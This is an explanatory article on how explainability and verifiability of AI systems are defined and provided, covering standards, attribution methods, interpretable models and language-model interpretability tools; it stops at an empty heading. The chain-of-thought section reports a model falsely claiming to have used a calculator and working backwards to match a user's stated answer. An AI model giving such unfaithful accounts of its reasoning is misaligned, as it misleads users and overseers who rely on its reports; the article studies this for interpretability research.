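# How explainability and verifiability of AI systems are defined, measured and provided in practice

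## What do explainability and verifiability mean?

Explainability is the degree to which people can get understandable and accurate reasons for an AI system's outputs. Verifiability is the degree to which someone can check whether a claim about an AI system or its outputs is true. Both matter most when a system helps make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or bail. Both are hard to provide, largely because modern AI systems follow rules that come from training rather than from a human author, in a form that people cannot simply read.

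### Why the weights do not show the reasons

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on examples, compares its outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed. Neural networks are the most common kind of large model. When one processes a loan application, it multiplies the applicant's numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to another layer, which does the same. Unlike the weights, these intermediate results, which engineers call activations, differ from one applicant to the next.

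Anyone who holds a copy of the model can print out all its weights, but a weight has no meaning by itself. A typical unit in a network computes max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where the x's are its inputs, the w's are weights and b is another learned number. If the sum is negative, the unit outputs zero and adds nothing to the result for that input, though the same unit may decide the result for another. What any one weight does therefore depends on the input and on many other weights, and large models have billions of them. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) write in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that an engineer can work out what an ordinary script does by inspecting it, but cannot do so for a trained model.

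A person can follow a very small model, such as a short list of rules or a formula with a handful of terms, from input to output. Researchers call such a model interpretable. Other models are not designed to be readable, so people rely on post-hoc explanations produced after training.

### Four overlapping terms

Interpretability, a related term, is the degree to which people can understand how a model works, and the word also refers to research on this question. Transparency is the availability of information about a system, its data, and how it was made and is used. A developer could be very transparent, publishing every weight and training document, without making the model any easier to understand.

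These boundaries are conventions, and many authors draw them differently. Rudner and Toner, in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, treat interpretability and explainability as two names for the same thing. The white paper *Transparent AI* (2025) uses interpretability for how a model functions internally and explainability for why it made a particular decision. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found three views in the literature: some authors hold that interpretable models are explainable by default, some hold the reverse, and some use the words interchangeably. Practitioners tend to distinguish the two terms. In the interviews behind *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants tied interpretability to the model's inner workings, and participants generally considered explainability the broader term. The sample was small and limited to people who work on language software,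 but the interviews suggest that the confusion extends beyond academic papers.

"Transparency" also has more than one meaning. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt uses it only for how people designed, tested and govern a system, and uses "interpretability" for how the model works. Other researchers call a model transparent when a person can see how it reaches its outputs. A bank that advertises a "transparent" credit model might therefore mean that the model is well documented or that its formula is readable.

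### Must an explanation be true?

Most of these differences are harmless once an author has stated a definition, but comparing the two main official documents reveals one that is not.

The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) define explainability in their technical specification TS 6254 as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". They recognise two kinds of reasons. A rationale identifies causes that did affect the decision. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, with no assumption about what caused it. Either one becomes an explanation when somebody expresses it in a form that people can understand. So a sound argument for refusing a loan can count as an explanation of the refusal even if it played no part in the model's computation.

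The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) handles the same problem by splitting it up. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, NIST's report on the subject, propose four principles:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients understand them.
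- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was built for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

A system can satisfy the explanation principle with wrong reasons, and the meaningful principle too if those reasons are easy to follow. Only the explanation accuracy principle rules them out. Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. A bank may be right to refuse an applicant and still give a false account of how its model reached that decision. The last principle, knowledge limits, has no counterpart in the ISO/IEC definition. In the report's example, a bird-classification program that receives a picture of an apple should answer that it found no bird.

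Many researchers also use "interpretable" and "explainable" to sort models and methods. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) defines interpretable AI as a "glass-box" model whose decision process developers and domain experts can understand directly. It defines explainable AI (XAI) as the research field that explains black-box models with a second, approximate model or with scores for the importance of each variable. Under these definitions, a short decision tree is interpretable but falls outside explainable AI. By contrast, ISO/IEC list inherently interpretable components among the approaches to explainability, and Phillips and colleagues treat a self-interpretable model as its own explanation.

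A model built to explain another by imitating it can reach the same answers in a different way, and its explanation of the original is then wrong. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose position Phillips and colleagues summarise, advises against black-box models for high-stakes decisions unless one can show that no interpretable model is as accurate. Mittelstadt is milder and regards approximate models as tools from which people can derive explanatory statements about the original.

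Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computed. NIST's explanation accuracy is close to it. ISO/IEC define "behavioural accuracy", which compares the outcomes an explanation leads to with the decisions the system made, so an imitation can score well on it without reaching those decisions the way the system did. For decisions about people, the stricter reading of explainability, which requires explanations to be faithful, seems better, because without that requirement a system could count as explainable if its explanations were merely plausible. The looser reading is still useful, since a person who only wants to know what to change before applying again may not need the full mechanism.

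### Which decision, and for whom

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model reaches its outputs in general, and a local one describes how it reached a single output. Suppose a bank computes a score of 0.05 × (income in thousands) − 0.9 × (missed payments) and approves anyone who scores above zero. The formula is the global explanation, and it shows that each missed payment lowers any applicant's score by 0.9 points. The local explanation for refusing an applicant with an income of 40,000 and three missed payments is the calculation 2.0 − 2.7 = −0.7.

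In a formula this simple, the local explanation follows from the global one. In a large network, a missed payment may weigh heavily for one applicant and hardly at all for another, so a true local explanation can exist without any short global one. Mittelstadt notes that people can understand only relatively simple models as a whole, and that a local explanation need not cover every step, since naming one critical input may be enough.

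Which of the two people want depends on their role:

- **Developers** want to find faults and predict failures. The University of York's *interpretability requirements* assign them mainly global understanding, with local explanations for odd cases.
- **Users** work with the output. A loan officer has to decide how far to rely on a score, much as in ISO/IEC's example of a judge who wonders whether a risk score is reliable for the case at hand.
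- **Affected people**, such as the applicant, want to know why this decision went against them and what they could change.
- **Auditors** ask whether the system meets stated requirements, which takes evidence about many decisions and about the organisation that runs the system.

One explanation rarely serves all of them. ISO/IEC accept that an explanation for an end user can put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings, so the applicant and the developer may receive different accounts of the same refusal. Zhong describes how even a careful account can mislead, because an analyst interprets the evidence and passes on only part of it, and the recipient then interprets that part against a different background. Finding out whether the recipient has understood requires asking or testing them.

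### What the checker can reach

A person's access to an AI system limits what they can explain or verify about it. Black-box access lets them send inputs and observe the outputs, and white-box access also lets them examine the weights and activations.

The phrase "black box" has two meanings that are easily confused, and ISO/IEC give them separate names. A closed box is a system from which people can obtain only outputs. An opaque box is a system that is not intrinsically interpretable. The toy credit formula, hidden behind a bank's website, is closed but not opaque. Publishing a large language model's weights means it is no longer closed, but it remains opaque even to an auditor with full access.

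Papers define grey-box access, the level between black-box and white-box, differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines it as a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines it as access to logs, prompts and records of the system's actions, with no view of the internals. Papers also differ on how to classify training data. *AI Forensics* counts it as part of white-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with source code and documentation. Readers can learn very little from a report of a "grey-box audit" unless it lists what the auditors received. Outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

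### Three things to verify

Claims about AI systems come in several sizes, and the evidence for one kind can be worthless for another.

The smallest is a claim about **an answer**. A person can check some answers, such as arithmetic results and mathematical proofs written for a computer to check, without knowing anything about the model that produced them. Answers that rest on documents are harder to check. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) distinguishes whether a cited passage supports the claim from whether anyone can later reconstruct the path from evidence to answer. For example, a system may cite the right passage, but if somebody later overwrites the document, nobody can confirm the citation.

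A claim about **a model's behaviour** covers many inputs, including ones nobody has tried. For example, a bank might claim that its credit model never changes its decision when only the applicant's name changes. Engineers use "verification" for checking whether a system meets its specification, and "validation" for checking whether the specification was the right one. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a research agenda from Singapore's AI safety institute, uses the same distinction (Singapore AISI, 2026). The bank could verify that its model ignores names and still fail validation, because ignoring names does not make lending fair.

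Evidence about behaviour comes mostly from tests on a sample of inputs, as *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes for systems built with machine learning. Formal verification gives stronger evidence because it proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set. However, Singapore AISI judges that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. Part of the difficulty is that some claims cannot be expressed mathematically. "Never refuses an applicant because of a higher income" can be, but somebody has to judge case by case whether a system "gives considerate advice".

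Another kind of claim is **a developer's statement** about training, testing or deployment, such as that the training data contained no medical records, that the model passed a certain test, or that the model now answering customers is the one that passed. No number of good answers from the model proves any of these. A matching hash, a short code computed from a file, shows that two copies of the file are identical. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that it gives no information about how the developer trained the model, and an outsider cannot settle that question by repeating the training run, because repeated runs do not reproduce the same weights bit for bit. The 2020 report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* called for statements of this kind to be precise enough that outsiders could hold developers to them. One proposed kind of evidence is attestation, a signed statement from hardware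 about which program and data it ran.

### One loan, two properties

Explanation and verification can help each other, though a system can have either without the other. Singapore AISI classifies interpretability research under verification, since knowing why a system behaves as it does is evidence about how it will behave. *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (2025), a paper on AI in mobile networks, describes the two as closely linked but defines them by different aims: verification checks a trained model against specific criteria, and explainability makes the model's behaviour understandable to people.

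Suppose a bank buys its credit scores from a vendor whose model is a large neural network. The bank refuses an applicant and sends a letter giving three missed payments as the reason. The applicant understands the reason and can confirm the missed payments from bank statements, but cannot confirm that they caused the refusal. The score may have depended mainly on the postcode, and the reason in the letter may be a justification in ISO/IEC's sense, a fact that would have been enough to refuse anyone. The loan officer sees only the score and the letter. The vendor allows no test queries and has kept no copy of the version that produced the score, so even the vendor can no longer find out what caused the refusal. If the vendor had kept that version and allowed black-box access, an auditor could have resubmitted the application with no missed payments. A second refusal would have shown that the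 missed payments were not decisive.

Suppose that the vendor opens the network to an auditor, who proves that, within a stated range of applications, a higher income with everything else unchanged never turns an approval into a refusal. The proof is a long series of bounds on activations, layer after layer. A computer can recheck it, and the result covers every application in the range, including those not yet submitted. But the proof does not explain why the applicant was refused, since the same property would hold for a network that refused everybody, and the auditor could not explain the refusal either.

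## How can a single decision be explained?

A bank that wants to explain why it refused an applicant can use a model simple enough to follow by hand, or keep a complex model and apply a post-hoc method to its output. A simple model can be explained exactly, though researchers disagree about how much less accurate it is. Post-hoc methods work on almost any model, but they give only partial explanations, and the most popular ones don't provide the information a refused applicant usually wants.

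### Scorecards, small trees and additive models

A scorecard gives points for a few facts and adds them up. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a five-line card for the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. For instance, two or more previous arrests add a point, an age of 18 to 24 adds another, and an age of 40 or over takes one away. A 22-year-old with two previous arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets 2 points, which the card converts into a risk of 73.1%. Anyone can redo the sum and see that the same person at 30 would have had 1 point and a risk of 50%.

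The card looks handmade, but an algorithm chose its lines and points from data. It searched for the whole-number points that minimise the prediction error plus a penalty for every line on the card. Algorithms for small decision trees and lists of if-then rules can work the same way, minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best model of this kind is computationally hard in general. But for criminal records from Broward County, Florida, an algorithm called CORELS solved the problem in under a minute and produced three rules about age, sex and previous offences. In a tree or rule list, the explanation of a decision is the path that led to it, such as "more than three previous offences, therefore predict arrest".

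An additive model has the form b + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + …, where each f is a curve that the algorithm learns and a person can plot. The income curve might rise steeply up to 30,000 and then flatten. A scorecard can only approximate this shape in steps. To explain one decision, the bank reads one number off each curve. The explainable boosting machine, a widely used additive model, builds its curves from many small trees.

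### LIME

When nobody can read the model itself, one option is to imitate it in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method for this called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs only black-box access. To explain how a model classified a text, the software takes these steps:

1. It makes thousands of copies of the text, each with some randomly chosen words deleted.
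2. It runs the model on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
4. It fits a linear formula to the weighted outputs, using only a handful of words. The coefficients of those words are the explanation.

For images, the software greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. The explanations gave high weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this reliance on unrelated words, and the classifier would have been of little use on posts from other sources.

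A linear formula imitates the model poorly if the model's output is strongly non-linear even close to the case being explained. Deleting parts of the input also fails to reveal some behaviour. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches will not show this, because the tone is not in any one patch. Random sampling adds noise too. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to it, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sources of uncertainty in the fitting that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the formula fits the sampled copies along with the explanation, which is a sensible precaution.

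### Shapley values and SHAP

Unlike LIME's coefficients, Shapley values have to add up to a specific total. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used them to divide a model's output among its input features, a method called SHAP.

Suppose that a credit model has two features, income and debt, and gives an applicant a score of 65. To treat a feature as unknown, the bank averages the score over the values that the feature takes in a reference group, here all past applicants. With neither feature known, the score is 50, the group's average. With only income known it is 60, with only debt known 40, and with both 65. How much each feature adds depends on which one the bank reveals first:

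| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 − 50 = +10 | 65 − 60 = +5 |
| Debt first | 65 − 40 = +25 | 40 − 50 = −10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +17.5 | −2.5 |

The two averages sum to 15, the full rise from 50 to 65. For any number of features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of features, v(S) is the score when only the features in the set S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features it is always ½.

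Debt gets a value of −2.5 even though it raises the score by 5 points once income is known, perhaps because high earners with loans in the training data had a record of repaying them. Without income, this applicant's debt lowers the score by 10 points. The value of −2.5 is the average of these two effects and describes neither situation. A letter telling the applicant that debt lowered the score would be hard to defend, since the bank did know the income. This problem can't arise in a purely additive model, because each feature adds the same amount regardless of the order in which features are added.

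The contributions also depend on the reference group. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with a group that has the same debts but higher incomes. The score with only income known stays at 60, but the average with neither known might be 70, and the score with only debt known 75. Income's contribution is now the average of 60 − 70 and 65 − 75, which is −10, and debt's is the average of 75 − 70 and 65 − 60, which is +5. Both signs have flipped, although the model, the applicant and the applicant's score are the same.

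Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that sum to the output, give zero to a missing feature, and never lower a feature's attribution when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They are unique only for a given method of filling in unknown features. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation, since 20 features have over a million subsets, so software usually estimates the values. One estimator, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear formula as LIME does, with weights that make the coefficients Shapley values. A common shortcut treats the features as independent, and the software may then score applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment.

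### Gradient maps for images

A photograph has far too many pixels for this kind of calculation. A gradient map instead shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score for a class, such as "husky". One backward pass through the network computes these slopes for all the pixels, and the software colours each pixel according to its slope. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the slopes over several copies of the image with random noise added.

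The slope of the output with respect to a feature can be zero even when the feature matters a great deal. Suppose the output is min(x, 1) and x is 2. A small change in x doesn't change the output, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies it by the feature's distance from its baseline value. From a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the attribution to x is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole output. For images the baseline is often plain black, so the attribution to a black pixel is always zero, even if its blackness identifies the object.

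Rudin's more basic objection is that a map shows which parts of an image the network uses but not how it uses them. In one example, a photograph's map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" is almost identical to its map of the evidence for "transverse flute".

### What attributions cannot reveal

If an attribution method is complete and linear, a positive attribution for income does not reliably mean that more income would help, though many people read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for all such methods, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

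For example, if income is the only feature, completeness fixes its attribution at 65 − 50 = 15, whether a slightly higher income would raise the score or lower it. In general, Bilodeau and colleagues can take any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, and construct a model that has both by adjusting its outputs far from the applicant, where some of the baseline cases lie. So no rule that uses only the attribution can reliably tell a rising score from a falling one. Its guaranteed rates of correct "rising" verdicts and correct "falling" verdicts add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

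The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to contain these constructions, and ordinary neural networks are. It concerns the worst case, though, and the networks that training produces could be better behaved. To find out, the team trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came out close to guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but on the three image datasets nothing clearly beat guessing. (How researchers test whether attributions are faithful is a larger subject, which a later section covers.)

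SHAP values are still valid as a division of the gap between a score and a baseline. For linear models, they also show what changing an input would do, and for very small changes the gradient shows this. For larger changes to nonlinear models, the reliable method is to change the input and run the model again. In one calculation by Bilodeau and colleagues, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect, more than 90% of the time, whether a 5% change in ten features would move the output by more than 1%, provided that the output never changes faster than the input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for single-feature scores on very simple functions of correlated features, and proves that scores for groups of features succeed where single-feature scores fail.

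### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the score would have been different if certain variables had been different and the rest had stayed the same. The applicant doesn't need to know how the model works to understand this explanation.

Suppose the applicant who scored 65 earns 40,000 and owes 12,000, and the bank lends to anyone who scores over 70. The bank tries other inputs and finds that an income of 44,000 with the same debt would score 71. It can then tell the applicant, "If you had earned 44,000, you would have got the loan."

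There are usually many such changes, so the software searches for a small one. It looks for an input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − target)² + d(x, x′),

and raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. The distance d adds up the changes in all features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies. If incomes typically vary by 10,000, the raise of 4,000 costs 0.4. Now suppose that debts typically vary by 5,000 and that owing 13,500 would also score 71, since this model rewards debt at this income. That change costs only 0.3, so on paper it is the cheapest. In life, somebody whom a bank has just refused may find no other lender, and taking on debt to qualify for debt is poor advice anyway. The raise may be just as impossible for someone on a fixed pension.

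The formula ignores what people can change unless someone adds that constraint. In a test on law-school admissions data, the search by Wachter and colleagues returned counterfactuals that changed black students' race. This was useful evidence that the model depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the model ignores it. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals, so that people are likely to be able to act on at least one. The method is not ready for photographs, because the smallest change that flips the output often consists of scattered pixel changes that people can barely see.

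All the methods so far relate an output to the input, whereas data attribution relates it to the training data. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) lists data attribution among the post-hoc methods. The method estimates how the output would differ if the developer had trained the model without particular examples. This can help a developer trace a strange refusal to a batch of mislabelled loans, but it is of little use to the applicant.

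### Should high-stakes decisions use only interpretable models?

Rudin thinks post-hoc explanations of black-box models shouldn't be used for decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment. An explanation that always matched the model could replace it, so an explanation that is needed alongside the model must sometimes be wrong. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and nobody knows which. An explanation can also give the same output as the model for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and found that the fitted model depended on race. COMPAS itself may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

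Complexity also does practical harm. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, over half of all forms contain at least one error. A judge who cannot see that the score ignores the seriousness of the current charge does not know to consider it separately.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for tables of meaningful features. The three CORELS rules predict arrests in Broward County about as well as COMPAS. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model, which it says performed no worse than a black box. The theoretical argument is that finite data usually leave many different models almost equally accurate, called a Rashomon set, and that a large set probably contains a simple model. *Falling Trees* (2026) cites later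 proofs that competitive simpler models exist for noisy tabular data.

Rudin recommends requiring deployers of a black box to prove that no interpretable model is as accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that this requirement would almost eliminate black boxes from high-stakes decisions. A weaker proposal would only require companies to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task.

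Recent evidence on **tabular data** supports much of this, but not the word "myth". Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, tested the assumed trade-off mainly with additive models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, read the result as strong evidence against the trade-off. Billa and Orlandi's team also compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines ranked first, clearly for predicting numbers and narrowly for classification. Because the benchmark includes no black boxes, it can show which interpretable model to try but not how much accuracy, if any, is lost by choosing one over a black box.

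*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) did include both kinds, on 51 datasets. The best results came from combinations of many different models, which nobody can follow by hand, and, on small datasets, from large pretrained networks. This is some evidence against the view in *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) that additive models are competitive on small tables in particular. But the TabArena ranking is based on how often one model beats another, and a model can win often by small margins.

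*XNNTab* (2025) reports the gaps on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that weights all classes equally. The better of logistic regression and a decision tree trailed the best black box by 0.015 on one dataset, 0.098 on another and 0.19 on a third. XNNTab itself, a neural network that rewrites its activations as a few features that people can label, cut the largest of these gaps to 0.004. The gap is therefore often negligible and occasionally large. The weaker proposal is hard to argue against because a lender can find out how large the gap is by trying both kinds of model.

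Decisions about **images** are harder to explain, because a short list of pixels means little to a person. Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a photograph with stored examples, such as the head or throat of a typical clay-colored sparrow, and add up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. A person can check the comparisons, but a deep network still computes how similar the parts are.

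The argument for interpretable models is hard to apply to **text**. Moshkovitz and colleagues, among them Rudin, accept that large language models have no known interpretable equivalent and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Attempts to change this add a layer of named concepts that the prediction must pass through. *Concept Layers* (2025) inserts such layers into existing language models and reports that the models keep their performance. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained such a model, Steerling-8B, from scratch with a library of over 33,000 concepts. Its score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from concepts and a remainder. Its average benchmark results came within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and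 the penalty for the added structure did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B is still much less interpretable than a scorecard, because a reader can see that a concept contributed to a word, but the network that detected the concept has billions of weights and is as opaque as any other.

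## How is the reasoning of a language model explained?

A feature attribution explains one number, such as a credit score. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each from the prompt and everything written so far. An answer of 500 tokens therefore needs 500 attributions, and those for later tokens often point to earlier parts of the answer, which need explaining themselves. The problem is worse for AI agents, which are language models that run programs or open web pages and then act on the results. If an agent deletes a file at step 40, an attribution that points to one word in an error message from step 39 reveals little about why the agent was working on that file.

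Scores also don't show the steps between input and output. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". High scores for "capital" and "Dallas" would be equally consistent with the model first working out that the state is Texas and with it having memorised the answer. Evidence about these steps has to come from the text the model writes or from its activations.

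### The model's own words

Many language models write a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning text that comes before the answer. It is the easiest explanation to obtain, and for an agent it can cover a whole series of actions. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, it can affect the answer, because the model computes every later token partly from it. But the model also does a lot of unwritten computation to produce each token, and its answer may not depend on the reasons in the text.

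In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit tracing, described below, to compare what Haiku wrote with what it computed. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model did compute the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of 23423, which the model can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none and the team found no trace of a real calculation. When the prompt also included an answer that the user claimed to have worked out by hand, Haiku worked backwards from it, picking an intermediate value that would give that answer after the next multiplication. When the team changed the user's answer, Haiku's working changed to match. These prompts were artificial, and the team had a good idea beforehand of what it would find. A later section covers how often chains of thought are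 unfaithful.

A model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong even when the answer is right. Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, and when asked how, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found that it had used two parallel calculations. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. According to the team, the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever weight changes reduced its errors, so the description need not match the method.

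### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. At one layer and one token, the activations form a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here w·h is a weighted sum of the activations, and σ turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. To find w and b, researchers record h for examples with and without the property and fit the formula to the labels, without changing the language model.

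Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained such a probe on about 4,000 prompts to recognise users who wanted help with something harmful. They tested it on prompts from other datasets, with disguises absent from the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, the probe scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time.

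This shows that the activations contain information about harmful intent, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ for how harmful a request is and h₂ for whether it is in French, and the rest of the model refuses whenever 3h₁ + 0h₂ exceeds a threshold. A probe with w = (0, 1) detects French perfectly, although French has no effect on refusals. To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations along w and see whether the output changes.

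A probe can also detect something that only correlates with the property. In an early version of the DeepMind data, only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have done well by detecting question marks. Smith and colleagues note that even the probe trained on cleaned data may combine many concepts rather than detect a single concept of harmful intent in the model.

### Sparse autoencoders

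People have to decide what a probe should look for and collect labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. They address the problem that a single unit in a language model typically responds to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have units. An SAE rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token:

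- **Encoder:** f = max(0, E·h + b)
- **Decoder:** ĥ = D·f + c
- **Loss:** ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c to minimise the loss, which is the error in reconstructing h plus a penalty on active features. A higher λ leaves fewer features to read but makes the reconstruction less accurate. The penalty also makes the remaining features too weak. If one feature has to reproduce an activation of 4 and λ is 1, the loss (4 − f)² + f is lowest at f = 3.5 rather than 4. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, introduced a variant meant to avoid such side effects.

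In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and found the best-known feature, which has high values on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. Anthropic reports that features like it also respond to images. Researchers label a feature by reading the examples on which it is most active, so this one became the Golden Gate Bridge feature. To intervene, they hold fᵢ at a high value, which adds a multiple of the feature's column in D to the activations, and let the model continue. Anthropic briefly offered the public a version altered this way, called Golden Gate Claude, which kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

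The intervention is good evidence that the feature affects the output, but the feature's label is less certain. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Someone who sees the feature weakly active in a transcript and concludes that the model is representing the bridge will usually be wrong.

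### Circuit tracing

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, connects features across layers to show how one leads to another. For the Dallas prompt, it works as follows:

1. Researchers train a relative of the SAE, called a cross-layer transcoder. Rather than copy activations, it learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's blocks of neurons from a few active features. The one for Haiku has 30 million features.
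2. They run the prompt and record the active features. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one, they add an "error node", a correction that nobody can interpret. They copy the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, from the original model.
3. They calculate how much each feature s contributes to each later feature t. The contribution is aₛ × wₛₜ, the activation of s times the strength of the connection. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input.
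4. They remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand, under names such as "Texas" and "say a capital".
5. They change the features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

In the graph for this prompt, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together promote "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento", which a memorised sentence could not explain.

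Even a graph as convincing as this leaves out a good deal. Haiku's transcoder has an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neurons in a smaller 18-layer model with a transcoder, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, on a test that left out easy tokens. In one representative graph, features accounted for 61% of the influence on the output, traced all the way back to the prompt, and error nodes accounted for the other 39%. Removing weak connections typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth but loses another 20% of the behaviour explained.

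The method also doesn't explain the attention patterns it copies, which are sometimes the most important part of the computation. In the cosine example, the graph shows Haiku working backwards from the user's answer but not why it attended to that answer. The transcoder can also reach an output through different steps from the model's. For a prompt about Copenhagen, a simpler transcoder that treats each layer separately found a chain of seven steps, which the cross-layer version merged into one. The merged graph is easier to read, but it is wrong if the model goes through those steps. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say even these successes capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

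### Putting activations into words

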